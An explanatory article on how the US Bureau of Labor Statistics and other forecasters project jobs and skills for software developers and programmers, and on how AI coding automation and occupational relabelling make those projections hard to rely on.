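# How reliable are job and skill forecasts for software work while AI automates programming?

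## What job forecasts are for, and what changes when AI does the job

An occupational employment forecast estimates how many people will hold a certain kind of job at a future date. Governments publish these forecasts, and students, colleges and ministries use them to decide what to study, teach and fund. Software jobs are hard to forecast because AI systems now write much of the code that people in these jobs used to write, while the forecasts rest largely on employment trends from before that change.

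A student who starts a four-year computer science degree in autumn 2026 will look for her first job in 2030 and may retire around 2070. In August 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projected that employment of software developers would grow by 10.2% from 2025 to 2035. That period covers her studies and only the first five years of her career. The projection has no figure for 2030, because BLS publishes a value only for the final year, according to its *Employment Projections Frequently Asked Questions*. A college that opens a new degree in 2027 has a similar problem, because it will have to hire lecturers before its first students graduate in 2031.

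### The vocabulary

In the technical note to its *Employment Projections*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) describes its results as what one would expect under specific assumptions, and says they are not a forecast. One assumption is full employment in 2035, so if a recession hit that year, the developer figure could be badly wrong even though the arithmetic was correct. A forecast, in the strict sense, states what its maker expects to happen, such as a consultancy's announcement that American firms will employ fewer developers in 2028 than today. In ordinary speech, the word covers projections too. BLS is being honest when it makes this distinction, but that is not much help to someone choosing a degree, who needs to know what will happen and has the projection to go on.

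The assumptions behind a job forecast can fail within months. Canada's government finished its 2024–2033 projections in spring 2024 and announced lower immigration targets that October, according to Employment and Social Development Canada's *Canadian Occupational Projection System (COPS)*. The department did not expect the lower targets to change the number of occupations facing shortages much, because immigration affects both the supply of workers and the demand for them.

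The forecast horizon is the number of years between when a forecast is made and the date it is about. The BLS developer figure, published in 2026 for 2035, has a horizon of nine years.

An occupation is a category of jobs in an official classification. The American Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) puts software developers and computer programmers in separate categories. A task is a piece of work that people in an occupation do. O*NET OnLine is the official American database of what each occupation involves. Its page *Computer Programmers* includes correcting errors in a program and rechecking the result among the tasks. For software developers, the database lists analysing what users need and whether a design is feasible within the time and budget.

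A skill is an ability that a job requires, such as writing Python, and one occupation draws on many. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) scores occupations on a broad computer skill that ranges from sending emails to programming. Computer programmers score highest, at 4.7, compared with 4.3 for software developers. Yet in the same table, BLS projects that programmers' employment will fall 7.3% by 2035. The occupation that depends most on a skill can shrink while others that need it grow, so a forecast for one occupation is a poor guide to demand for the skill.

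### Why a shrinking occupation still has openings

Openings are jobs for people entering an occupation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational openings and separations* defines them as the net change in employment plus separations, which occur when people leave the occupation to retire or do other work. A developer who moves from one software firm to another creates no opening in this sense, because the move doesn't change the number of vacant jobs.

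Suppose a town has 100 programmers and its employers will need only 94 in ten years. Five programmers retire or change occupation each year, or 50 over the decade. If employers leave six of those jobs empty and fill the rest, the occupation shrinks by 6% but still takes in 44 newcomers.

The proportions are close to real ones. In its 2024–34 edition, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer Programmers* profile projects that employment will fall from 121,200 to 113,900, with about 5,500 openings a year, all to replace workers who leave the occupation. Over ten years, that is about 55,000 openings, or 45% of the starting workforce.

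Most openings in growing occupations also come from replacing people who leave. For developers and software testers together, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* projects 106,100 openings a year and 185,400 new jobs over the decade. Growth therefore accounts for about 18,500 openings a year, and departures for the remaining 87,600. The openings from departures depend on employers hiring someone when a worker leaves. If an employer gives that work to an AI system instead, no one is laid off, but there is one fewer job for applicants. Some openings also go to people transferring from other occupations rather than to graduates.

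### Who relies on these numbers

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) lists school and college students, their parents and teachers, and careers advisers first among the users of its national job projections. State workforce agencies base state and local projections on the national ones, and BLS says policymakers use both sets to decide on education funding and which programs colleges offer. An error in the national projections can therefore affect a community college's programs even if the college never looked at those projections.

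*Projecting the Occupational Structure of Employment in OECD Countries* (Hughes, 1993) describes how planners from the early 1950s to the early 1970s believed that projections would be accurate enough to match the flow of graduates to the needs of production. When the projections fell short of this, forecasters began presenting their work as general guidance for governments, firms and individuals. But two recent policies show that money and legal rights still depend on such guidance.

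The United States has extended Pell Grants, its federal grants for undergraduates with financial need, to job training courses of 8 to 15 weeks. The Department of Education's rule, *Accountability in Higher Education and Access through Demand-Driven Workforce Pell* (2026), allowed colleges to start on 1 July 2026. A state governor must first approve each course as preparation for high-skill, high-wage or in-demand work, and an occupation can qualify as in demand if it "currently has or is projected to have" enough positions to matter to the economy. A projection can therefore help a course qualify for federal money, but to remain eligible, at least 70% of students must complete the course and at least 70% must be in work about half a year after leaving. Any job counts for the first three years, but from the 2029–30 award year the job must be in the occupation that the course prepares for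 or a comparable one. A course for work that AI had taken over would probably fail that test eventually, but only after some students had taken it.

Canada considers expected labour shortages when selecting immigrants. Since 2022 its immigration minister has been able to invite people to apply for permanent residence by category, including by occupation. According to the Government of Canada's *Express Entry Year-End Report 2023*, the minister must consult on labour market conditions, including "occupations expected to face shortage conditions", before setting the categories. Participants in the first consultation named information technology among the areas of greatest need, and science, technology, engineering and mathematics became one of six categories. Job Bank, the government's employment site, says Canada's official projections aim to identify occupations that may face a shortage or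 surplus over ten years. BLS does not estimate shortages or surpluses. Its method assumes that the supply of labour meets demand, so its projected growth of 10.2% is not evidence that the United States will be short of developers.

### Three ways in which automation can spoil a forecast

#### Past trends stop being a guide

Forecasters measure how employment, output and productivity have moved together and assume those relationships will continue. A small change in the growth rate of any of these three compounds over ten years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the amount of software the economy buys grows by 5% a year and output per developer grows by 4%. Employment then rises by about 1% a year, or 10% over the decade. If AI raises the growth of output per developer to 6% and nothing else changes, employment falls by 9% over the decade instead. That decline could be avoided if cheaper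 software led customers to buy a good deal more of it.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) writes that its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if technology advances much faster than it has in the past. It adds that faster productivity growth spread evenly across industries would raise its output figures but not change its employment figures, because it assumes full employment. Uneven growth would change the employment figures, but BLS has no data from which to estimate how uneven AI's effect will be. It therefore assumes technology will progress as it has in the past, and considers any other assumption highly speculative.

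Its defence is that new technology has tended to change occupations gradually, because jobs combine many tasks and employers need time to work out how to use a new tool. That is a fair objection to predicting mass unemployment from a demonstration of a new model. But the argument relies on past experience, and the user of the forecast needs to find out whether that experience still applies to programming.

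#### The job itself is redefined

A job forecast projects how many people will hold a job title, but their work can change even if the number proves right. Hughes rightly calls occupation "an imperfect proxy for skill." BLS expects companies to automate repetitive programming tasks, and it expects some higher-skilled tasks to move from programmers to software developers. BLS already says in its profile of developers that writing code is not their main responsibility. Employment of developers could reach the projected level in 2035 with most of them specifying and checking code that AI systems write. A college that had expanded its coding courses because of the projection would then have taught the wrong skills, even though the projection was accurate.

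Titles also move between categories. O*NET OnLine now gives "Prompt Engineer", a person who writes instructions for AI models, as an example of an apprenticeship title under computer programmers. Job numbers in the two software occupations have recently moved in opposite directions. The BLS figure for programmers fell from 121,200 in 2024 to 110,800 in 2025, which is already below the 113,900 that the earlier edition projected for 2034. Over the same year, the figure for developers rose from 1,693,800 to 1,717,800.

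The totals show a collapse in programmer jobs and steady growth in developer jobs. Some programmers may have lost their jobs to automation, while others may be doing much the same work under the title of developer. Part of the change may also come from revised data, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics warns that editions are not always comparable. The totals don't show how much each of these explanations contributed.

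#### Students and employers react

A job forecast can change the number of people who train for the job. A student who began a degree in autumn 2023 could have read in BHEF's *What Occupational Trends and Jobs Are Expected to See the Most Growth* that software developer employment would grow 26% by 2032. O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends* gives the projected growth for 2024–34 as 16%. When the student's final year began, the projected growth was 10.2%.

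Each edition covers a different decade, so the percentages are not strictly comparable. However, the projected number of developers has also fallen. BLS now expects 1,892,600 in 2035, whereas a year earlier it expected 1,961,400 in 2034. All three editions projected growth, which fits the advice in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) to read the direction and relative size of a change rather than its exact value. But the exact value may have mattered a good deal to someone who enrolled because of the 26% projection.

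If many students respond to a high forecast at once, they graduate together about four years later and compete for the same first jobs. A low forecast may discourage so many students that employers run short of developers just as demand recovers. The BLS projection doesn't account for either outcome because it assumes that supply and demand will meet. Similarly, a company that expects AI to do junior developers' work may stop hiring juniors before AI can do that work, and some years later it may find too few experienced people to hire.

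These reactions can push employment above or below the forecast, so forecasters cannot apply a standard correction. The reactions also make a forecast harder to judge afterwards. If a predicted shortage never came, the forecast may have been wrong, or it may have prevented the shortage by attracting more students. Hughes reports that official agencies in Western Europe also faced political consequences whenever they published occupational projections, and that by the 1980s independent research institutes had taken over most of the work.

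Someone who has to rely on a forecast for software work can first check which jobs or skills it counts, how its makers calculated it, and how accurate earlier forecasts were, including those for jobs that technology was changing. They can then examine the conditions that AI may have changed, namely how much programming it does, how much demand rises when software gets cheaper, and what hiring and employment data show so far. Comparing rival forecasts and choosing a range to plan for is worthwhile only after these checks.

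## Identifying which job or skill the forecast counts

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) treats programmers and software developers as separate occupations, and projects 7.3% fewer programmers and 10.2% more developers by 2035. Most people use the two terms interchangeably, so someone who wants the forecast for developers could look up programmers and find a decline instead of growth.

### Programmers and developers

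In the official descriptions, developers work out what a program should do and how its parts fit together, and programmers turn that design into code, test it and fix the mistakes. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has no separate category for software engineers and treats them as a type of software developer. Median pay in May 2025 was $135,980 for developers and $100,390 for programmers.

Workplaces don't separate programmers from developers as clearly as the job categories do. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) says that the duties overlap in some businesses, where programmers may also have to design programs. O*NET OnLine lists "Java Developer" among the job titles that people in the programmer category report. BLS also writes that "some developers write code themselves", but most of them probably do, because it counts 1.7 million developers and only 110,800 programmers, who could hardly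 write the code for all of them. The projection for developers is therefore normally the more relevant one for a student who wants to write software for a living.

### Why headlines about programmers mislead

The March 2025 *Fortune* article *Employment for computer programmers in the U.S. has plummeted to its lowest* (Rogelberg, 2025) reported that programmer employment had fallen 27.5% in about two years, to its lowest level since 1980. The fall began soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT. VICE reported that developer jobs had dropped by only 0.3%, so a reader who takes "programmer" in its everyday sense would wrongly conclude that more than a quarter of coding jobs had gone.

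Combining the two percentages requires knowing the size of each group. DeLong, in *Coding Agents as a Continuation of the Normal Technological Development*, puts the United States at 2.25 million developers and 250,000 programmers in 2025. With those numbers, the two occupations together would have shrunk by about 4%, which is much less than the headlines suggest but still a loss of roughly 100,000 jobs.

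The longer history also weakens the link with ChatGPT. Rogelberg reports that programmer employment peaked above 700,000 in the early 2000s and had dropped to about half that by 2025. The 27.5% fall implies that there were about 480,000 programmers when the recent decline began, so more than half of the drop from the peak had already happened.

Half of 700,000 is 350,000, nearly three times the 121,200 programmers that BLS counted for 2024 in its projections. The figures differ because Rogelberg's come from the Current Population Survey, in which households describe their own jobs, while the projections rely mainly on a survey of employers. A woman who calls herself a programmer may be listed as a developer by her employer.

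Counts of developers differ too. In *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, the economist Bessen (2026) gives 2.5 million for February 2026. That equals DeLong's combined count of developers and programmers, so Bessen may be counting both. Even if so, the figure is 37% higher than the BLS total for the two occupations. Applying the projected growth of 10.2% to Bessen's number would give 255,000 new jobs by 2035, whereas BLS projects 174,700.

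### What became of the programmers of 2010

The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 363,100 programmers in 2010 and projected 12% growth, or 43,700 more jobs, by 2020, though it noted that companies often hire programmers in countries with lower wages. A later edition projected an 8% decline over ten years because of this offshore hiring, CIO Dive reported. The 2023–33 edition projected a decline of about 10%.

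In *Software Developers*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2012) projected 30% growth for developers over the same decade as the 12% projection for programmers. The table shows both projections beside the later counts.

| | Computer programmers | Software developers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 363,100 | 913,100 | 1,276,200 |
| 2020, as projected in 2012 | 406,800 | 1,184,000 | 1,590,800 |
| 2024 | 121,200 | 1,693,800 | 1,815,000 |
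| 2025 | 110,800 | 1,717,800 | 1,828,600 |
| 2035, as projected in 2026 | 102,700 | 1,892,600 | 1,995,300 |

By 2024 there were 70% fewer programmers than BLS had projected for 2020. From 2010 to 2025 the occupation shrank by an average of 7.6% a year, slightly more than the total decline BLS now projects for the next decade. If the past rate continued, fewer than 60,000 programmers would remain in 2035.

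The 2012 BLS projections were badly wrong about how many people would be called programmers, but close on the number of people who make software, counting the two occupations together. They implied combined growth of 2.2% a year, and the combined total grew by 2.4% a year from 2010 to 2025.

#### How much of the fall was relabelling

Between 2010 and 2025, the number of programmer jobs fell by 252,300, while the number of developer jobs grew by 804,700. Even if every lost programmer job had been reclassified as a developer job, that would explain just under a third of the growth in developer jobs, so most of the growth must have come from elsewhere. Reclassification could in principle explain the entire fall in programmer jobs.

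Relabelling and the merging of duties probably played a large part in the fall in American programmer jobs, though the jobs that companies automated or moved to countries with lower wages are real losses. In 2010 there were two and a half developers for each programmer, so one group might plausibly have designed software while the other wrote the code. That division is no longer possible now that the ratio is 15 to one, yet BLS describes the two jobs in almost the same words as in 2012. Developers must have taken over much of the coding.

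The same may have happened in the recent fall in the number of programmers. *Programmers Are Either Disappearing, or Being Called Something Else* reports that Dimitris Papanikolaou, an economist at Northwestern University, suggests jobs may be shifting within organisations to occupations that AI complements rather than replaces. To test this, researchers would have to follow individual workers and see whether those no longer counted as programmers left software work or stayed in it under another title.

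#### Revisions of the classification

Changes to the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) can create or remove apparent growth. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the 2010 revision made 81 of 840 occupations impossible to compare between 2006 and 2016, and may have slightly changed the meaning of others. The revision cannot explain the decline in programmers after 2010, because the count of 363,100 already used the new codes.

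A later revision matters more here because it combined two categories that BLS kept separate in 2010: developers of applications, such as games, and developers of systems software, such as operating systems. A comparison with 2010 therefore has to add the two older categories together. Comparing today's developers with only the 520,800 applications developers of 2010 would make the occupation appear to have more than tripled, when it actually grew by 88%.

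Software testers are harder to compare because they had no separate category in 2010, when some may have been counted as developers or programmers. BLS counted 187,600 testers in 2025. The software workforce grew by 43% over the 15 years if the comparison leaves them out and by 58% if it includes them all. The true figure should lie somewhere between.

### Data scientists and the missing category

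Past projections are even harder to judge when the occupation is new. *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?* (Heppner, 2024) compares 553% growth in data scientist jobs with a BLS projection of 23%. But the BLS list of occupations for 2010, in *Replacement needs*, does not include data scientists. The 23% projection was almost certainly for an older category, and the size of the error depends on which category.

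Simple arithmetic narrows down which job the figure counts. After growth of 553%, the final number is 6.53 times the first. Gabriel's *Data Scientist Fourth Fastest-Growing U.S. Job, Says BLS* reports that BLS counted 245,900 data scientists in 2024. If the growth ended at that count, it would have started from about 37,700 people. Heppner was writing in September 2024 and probably had only an earlier, lower count, which would make the starting group even smaller.

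This rules out "computer occupations, all other", the category for computer jobs that fit nowhere else, which had 209,700 people in 2010. Statisticians are a likelier match, with 25,100 people, or 28,200 including mathematicians. But statisticians still have a category separate from data scientists, with 31,300 people in 2025. Many of today's data scientists must have come from other categories, and some were probably doing similar work before the data scientist category existed.

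The 553% figure therefore mixes new jobs with existing jobs that moved to a new category. It is good evidence that a ten-year projection can miss an occupation that the classification does not yet contain, but we can learn little from it about the usual size of BLS errors. BLS's current projection for data scientists will be a fairer test because it uses the same occupation name for both years. BLS counted 275,600 data scientists in 2025 and projects 34.6% more by 2035.

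### AI jobs without a category

The BLS table for 2025–35 has no computer or mathematical occupation named after AI, just as data science had no category of its own in 2010. A machine learning engineer, who builds systems that learn from data, might count as a software developer (10.2% projected growth), a data scientist (34.6%), a computer and information research scientist (21.8%) or one of the "all other" computer workers (5.1%). The official outlook for the same job therefore depends heavily on how it is classified.

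In *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics discusses AI using its existing occupational categories. It expects AI adoption to bring strong job growth in computer and mathematical occupations, and it projects 33.5% more data scientists over that decade. This projection is useful to someone who wants to become a data scientist, but a college can't use it to estimate how many machine learning engineers employers will want.

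Lightcast's *Projected Occupation Growth Data*, a commercial forecast, covers "specialized occupations" that are narrower than the official ones. The company estimates growth from job postings using its own undisclosed method, then combines the result with BLS projections and official employment figures. Agreement between its forecast and the BLS projection is weak confirmation, since the forecast is partly based on that projection.

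Forecasts can also differ for the same job title and years. Arizona State University's careers site lists a 1.8% decline in employment for computer programmers from 2025 to 2035, about a quarter of the decline that BLS projects. A student who saw only the university's page would think employment in the occupation was almost stable.

### How forecasters predict demand for a skill

A college deciding whether to teach more Python needs a forecast for the skill itself. Burning Glass Institute's *Data Science is for Everyone* (2024) argues that data science has spread from a small group of specialists into many jobs and industries. The number of data scientists therefore leaves out everyone else who now needs data science skills.

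Forecasters therefore turn to online job advertisements, in which employers list what they want. Garcia de Macedo, Baldwin and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Skills Demand Forecasting via Representation Learning of Temporal Dynamics*, used advertisements that the data company Emsi Burning Glass had gathered from websites and tagged with about 17,000 skills. Raw counts would give too much weight to occupations that advertise heavily, so the researchers, most of them at IBM, calculated a "skill share" for each occupation every month:

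skill share = (advertisements in the occupation that mention the skill ÷ all advertisements in the occupation) × (people employed in the occupation ÷ all people employed)

Suppose 40% of advertisements for developers mention Python and developers make up 1% of all workers. Multiplying these gives a skill share of 0.4%, so roughly four workers in every thousand are developers who use Python. Adding the shares for other occupations gives an estimate for the whole economy.

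#### What the advertisements miss

The estimate assumes that people already in a job use the same skills that employers ask of newcomers. This assumption may fail just when a technology is spreading. If a company trains its 200 developers to use an AI coding tool and hires nobody, their skills change without appearing in any job advertisement. Conversely, an employer may add a fashionable skill to an advertisement for work that rarely needs it.

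Employers also leave skills they take for granted out of job ads. Garcia de Macedo and colleagues note that an employer looking for a data scientist may not mention Microsoft Excel. A basic skill can therefore seem to decline because employers expect everyone to have it. Online data also cover professional work better, since employers advertise many jobs that require less education on signs or by word of mouth. The researchers limited their forecasts to computer and mathematical occupations partly for this reason.

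#### Why credible forecasts reach only about a year

Garcia de Macedo and colleagues trained neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples, on monthly skill shares from 2010 onwards. They held back the last months of the data, up to the end of 2019, and compared the networks' forecasts with them. The table gives one model's errors for three groups of related skills. An error of zero would mean a perfect forecast, and the researchers scaled the errors so that common and rare skills can be compared.

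| Skill group | 6 months ahead | 12 months | 24 months | 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business management | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Python | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Machine learning | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 1.74 |

The error for the Python group quadrupled between the first year and the second. Machine learning, the group a student of AI would most want to know about, was the hardest of the eleven to predict three years ahead. Broad career areas, such as information technology as a whole, were much easier to predict, with an average error of 2.2% after one year and 6.7% after three.

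The researchers consider their forecasts credible for "about a year", compared with up to 20 years of schooling and some 40 years of work. They recommend such forecasts for short courses in fast-changing tools, but say the forecasts are of little use for judging the lifelong value of mathematics or grammar. Political and economic shocks affect their model's predictions only after employers change their job advertisements. The model would have had no advance data on ChatGPT, which appeared almost three years after the test period ended. Even a one-year forecast may therefore be optimistic for coding skills now.

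### How work changes inside an occupation

Garcia de Macedo and colleagues also repeated their calculation with each occupation's share of employment fixed at its 2010 level, and most of the results hardly changed. So demand for skills had shifted mainly because employers asked for different skills within the same occupations, and much less because some occupations had grown and others had shrunk.

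Freeman, Ganguli and Handel, in *Within Occupation Changes Dominate Changes in What Workers Do*, found the same pattern across a much wider range of work. They used the surveys behind O*NET, in which workers describe their own jobs, and compared answers from around 2005 with answers from around 2015. For each feature of work, such as how much a job depends on knowledge of computers, they split the change in the national average into three parts:

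change in average = Σ(starting job share × change in score) + Σ(starting score × change in job share) + Σ(change in score × change in job share)

Σ means the sum over all occupations. The first term is the change within occupations, with the mix of jobs held constant. The second is the effect of people moving between occupations, with the work in each held constant. The third is the effect of both changing at once.

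The importance of computer knowledge rose by 0.241 points on a five-point scale. Change inside occupations added 0.235 points, the shift between occupations subtracted 0.012, and the combination of the two added the remaining 0.018. Change inside occupations also had the larger effect for all 17 features the researchers examined most closely and for 222 of the 244 survey questions. They cite a European study that found the same for seven of eight features of work.

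A projection of developer numbers therefore describes the less important part of that decade's change, which is a serious problem for anyone using it to plan a curriculum.

The evidence is limited to 371 occupations with about 60% of American employment, and the surveys usually reached only 20 to 40 workers in each occupation. The mix of jobs also barely changed between 2005 and 2015, so shifts between occupations could have had little effect. Those shifts could matter more if AI now moves people between occupations much faster.

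The result also depends on how finely the classification divides work. The method counts a programmer becoming a developer as a move between occupations, but it would count the same move as a change within one occupation if the classification put both jobs in the same category.

### A checklist for reading the label

1. Find the official code as well as the job title. In the United States, software developers are 15-1252 and computer programmers are 15-1251. Check whether the figure also includes testers, as the BLS headline of 185,400 new jobs does.
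2. Find out who was counted and by which survey. Do not apply a growth rate from one source to a starting number from another.
3. When someone compares an old projection with what happened, check that the category existed at the start and kept its meaning. If workers may have moved to a neighbouring category, add the two together and compare again.
4. If the job has no official category, ask which categories or advertisements the forecaster used in its place, and whether the BLS projection is already part of the result.
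5. For a skill, check whether the number refers to workers or to mentions in advertisements, and how far ahead it looks. Beyond about a year, a forecast for a single fast-changing skill is too uncertain to decide what a degree should teach.

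## How the official projection is calculated

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) derives its projection for software developers from projections for the whole economy. Its staff first estimate how many Americans will want jobs in 2035, then what the economy will produce, then how many workers each industry will need. Near the end, they divide each industry's jobs among occupations, which gives the projected 10.2% growth for developers. In its handbook, the BLS describes the basic method as largely unchanged since the late 1970s. Staff go back and revise earlier steps when a later one gives an implausible result, which is why most arrows in the flow chart in the BLS's *Employment Projections Methods Overview* point both ways.

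### From population to jobs in each industry

#### The labour force

BLS takes population projections from the Census Bureau and divides them into groups by age, sex, race and ethnicity. For each group it projects the participation rate, the share of people who have a job or are looking for one. Extending past trends in a straight line could push a rate above 100%. For example, a rate that rose from 80% to 90% in one decade would reach 110% two decades later.

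The staff therefore convert each participation rate into odds, the number of people in the labour force for each person outside it, and extend the logarithm of the odds in a straight line. In this example, the odds rise from 4 to 9, a factor of 2.25. Another decade at the same pace would raise them to 20.25, a participation rate of 95%.

Adding up the groups gives the labour force, which sets the main limit on growth in the later steps of the projection. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projects that total employment will rise by 3.5%, from 170.3 million jobs in 2025 to 176.2 million in 2035, compared with 10.9% over the previous decade. BLS attributed similarly slow growth in its previous projections largely to an ageing population, so the projected slowdown in total employment is not a sign that it expects AI to destroy jobs.

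#### The whole economy

BLS then enters its labour force projection into a model of the American economy that it licenses from S&P Global Market Intelligence. It also supplies assumptions about growth in labour productivity (output per hour of work), inflation, energy prices and other factors. The model projects gross domestic product and its main parts, such as household spending, business investment and exports.

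BLS assumes full employment in the final year of each projection, so if the figure for developers falls from one edition to the next, the reason can't be that BLS has become more pessimistic about the business cycle.

#### Industry output

Next, BLS divides the spending among products and traces it to the industries that make them. If a shopper pays $20 for a sweater and $10 of that is the shop's markup, BLS credits $10 to textiles and $10 to retail. Otherwise it would project too many textile workers and too few shop assistants.

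Industries also buy from each other. When a bank pays a monthly fee for online software, the payment is a cost of running the bank, and it doesn't appear separately in gross domestic product. BLS accounts for such purchases with this formula:

g = D(I − BD)⁻¹e

Here e lists final demand for each product, and g lists the output that each industry must produce. B gives the inputs each industry needs per dollar of output, D gives the share of each product that each industry makes, and I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. With only one industry and one product, D is 1 and the formula becomes ordinary division. If customers want $100 million of software, and making each dollar's worth uses up 20 cents' worth of other software, total output must be 100 ÷ (1 − 0.2), or $125 million, of which $25 million is used up in making software.

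BLS first estimates B and D for the final year from past relationships, and analysts then adjust those estimates. If AI led banks to build software that they now rent, the figures in B would change, and output would move out of the software industry.

#### Industry employment

To turn output into jobs, BLS estimates how the hours worked in each industry have varied with its output, its wages relative to its prices, and the passage of time. The time trend stands for technological change. If an industry has needed 2% fewer hours each year to produce the same output, the projection assumes that this trend will continue. BLS then uses projected weekly hours to convert total hours into jobs.

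Analysts review the productivity growth that the results imply and can adjust an industry's projected employment if they expect a break with the past. Otherwise, the projection extends the past pace of progress to 2035.

### From industries to occupations

The last stage uses staffing patterns, the share of each occupation in an industry's employment. BLS takes the present shares from a large survey of employers and projects what they will be in ten years. The calculation itself is simple:

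jobs in an occupation = Σ (jobs in an industry × the occupation's share of that industry's jobs)

The sum covers all industries. BLS projects self-employed workers separately and in less detail, because the samples are too small to divide by both industry and occupation.

Suppose an economy has a software industry with 100,000 jobs, 30% of them for developers, and a banking industry with 200,000 jobs, 5% of them for developers. That makes 30,000 developers in software and 10,000 in banking. Over the next ten years, the software industry grows by 20%, to 120,000 jobs, and banking shrinks by 5%, to 190,000. Developers still hold 5% of banking jobs. The table shows the results for three different developer shares in the software industry.

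| Developers' share of software jobs in ten years | Developers in software | Developers in banking | Total | Change from 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31.5% | 37,800 | 9,500 | 47,300 | +18% |
| 30% (no change) | 36,000 | 9,500 | 45,500 | +14% |
| 24% | 28,800 | 9,500 | 38,300 | −4% |

Every row uses the same growth or decline for each industry. The projection shows strong growth if software firms are expected to need slightly more developers per hundred staff, and a decline if they are expected to need six fewer. The total stays at 40,000 if developers' share of software firms' staff falls to about 25.4%.

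#### How much of the projected growth comes from rising shares

The official projection covers about 300 industries. In its profile of the occupation, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that 29% of developers work in computer systems design, which mostly means firms that build and run software for clients. It reports that 11% work in finance and insurance, 10% in software publishing, 8% in manufacturing and 6% in company head offices.

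Those figures can be used for a rough check of the 2024–34 edition, in which BLS projected 15.8% more developers. It projected that employment would grow by 15.8% in computer systems design (coincidentally the same figure), 19.3% in software publishing, 3.4% in finance and insurance and 4.4% in head offices, with no growth in manufacturing. If developers kept a constant share of each industry's jobs, and the industries that employ the other 36% of them grew at the national average of 3.1%, the number of developers would rise by about 8%. Even if those other industries grew as fast as professional services, at 7.5%, the increase would be about 10%.

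Between 40% and 50% of the projected growth came from BLS's judgement that employers would use more developers per hundred staff. This estimate is approximate because it applies developers' 2025 distribution across industries to the 2024–34 growth rates.

#### How BLS judges a change in share

The staff read articles, interview experts and look at past data and other organisations' projections. They then sort the changes they expect into five kinds, and AI could bring about any of them in software work:

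- Demand change alters what an industry produces. A carmaker that puts more software into its cars needs more developers.
- Sourcing change alters who employs the workers, as when a bank closes its software department and hires an outside firm.
- Productivity change alters how much each worker produces. A developer with an AI coding tool may finish in a day what used to take three.
- Occupational substitution moves a task to another occupation. A marketing manager might build a simple app that used to need a developer.
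- Capital/labour substitution moves a task from people to machines, such as an AI system that fixes reported errors on its own.

Analysts weigh these against each other and combine them into one number, the change in the occupation's share of the industry's jobs.

Occupations' shares of an industry's employment must add up to 100%, so lowering one raises the others. If a software firm has 30 developers and 70 other staff, and AI halves the number of developers it needs, the firm will have 15 developers among 85 people, or 17.6%. A forecaster who entered 17.6% but left total employment at 100 would project 17.6 developers and 82.4 other staff, which is about 12 more people in sales, accounts and other roles than the firm needs. BLS guards against this error by having specialists check that staffing patterns and industry productivity are consistent, but doing so well requires a reasonable estimate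 of how much labour AI saves.

### Openings

Finally, BLS estimates how many workers will leave each occupation. It uses two probit regressions, statistical models that here estimate the chance of a yes-or-no outcome from workers' personal characteristics and details of their jobs. One estimates the chance that a worker will leave the labour force, and the other the chance that they will move to a different occupation. BLS applies the results to the people now in the occupation and adds the expected departures to the net growth in jobs.

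The careers site MyFuture lists 140,100 openings a year for developers and testers combined in the 2023–33 edition of the projections. The latest edition has 106,100, or 24% fewer. Slower projected growth accounts for roughly 14,000 of the 34,000 difference. The other 20,000 or so comes from BLS now expecting fewer people to leave these occupations, so a student who compared only the growth rates would miss the larger part of the change.

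Cedefop, the EU agency for vocational training, produces the European Union's official projections. Like BLS, it starts with a model of the whole economy, then projects employment by industry and by occupation. Its occupational groups are much broader, so software developers are counted as "ICT professionals", together with database and network specialists. Applications programmers belong to the same group, which avoids the American problem of workers moving between the two titles, but it also means there is no separate figure for developers. Cedefop also projects the supply of workers by level of qualification, which BLS doesn't do.

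### Where AI enters the calculation

AI can affect the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projection through the assumption that technology advances at its historical pace and through adjustments to particular industries and occupations. BLS defends this assumption in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, a factsheet that accompanied the latest edition, saying it "has generally proven strong", but accepts that AI may speed up technological progress.

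The assumption allows for automation. Past trends include decades in which better programming languages and tools made developers more productive, and BLS assumes that kind of improvement will continue. It leaves out any acceleration unless analysts find enough evidence to adjust a particular figure.

#### Which occupations BLS examines

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) covers about 800 occupations, too many to study AI's effect on each in depth. *Projecting AI Impacts on Employment*, a poster by BLS staff, describes how they used researchers' scores of AI exposure (how far AI can do an occupation's tasks) to choose which occupations to examine. The scores don't determine the projection, and BLS warns in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* that its own exposure ratings are not forecasts of employment.

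For the latest edition, the staff considered several types of AI, including agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Most of the resulting changes were in computing and mathematics, the arts and media, business administration and legal services. The factsheet has no figures for individual occupations. Some of the changes, according to the factsheet, adjusted or removed factors from earlier editions, so a change to the projection for a computing occupation isn't necessarily a new estimate of AI's effect.

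BLS makes such adjustments only when it finds convincing evidence of a lasting change. It adjusted for digital cameras, for example, but not for driverless trucks. This rule protects the projections from hype, but it also means that BLS will tend to recognise a real change late. If good evidence about AI takes three years to collect, BLS will publish three editions without it, and students will use those editions to choose degrees.

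#### The published reasons

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) lists the factors behind its changes to staffing patterns. For the 2024–34 projections, it gave two for software developers, and both raise their share of jobs. The first is that a growing number of devices contain software and connect to the internet. The second applies to scientific research firms, which need developers for work in areas such as AI, robotics and self-driving vehicles.

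BLS lowered the share for computer programmers, who hold 121,200 jobs, because of automation and the move of tasks to other computer occupations. It did not count the automation of code against software developers, who hold 1.7 million jobs and evidently write most of the code. For information security analysts, BLS recorded both growing demand and a slight offset from AI tools, and it could have recorded a similar offset for developers.

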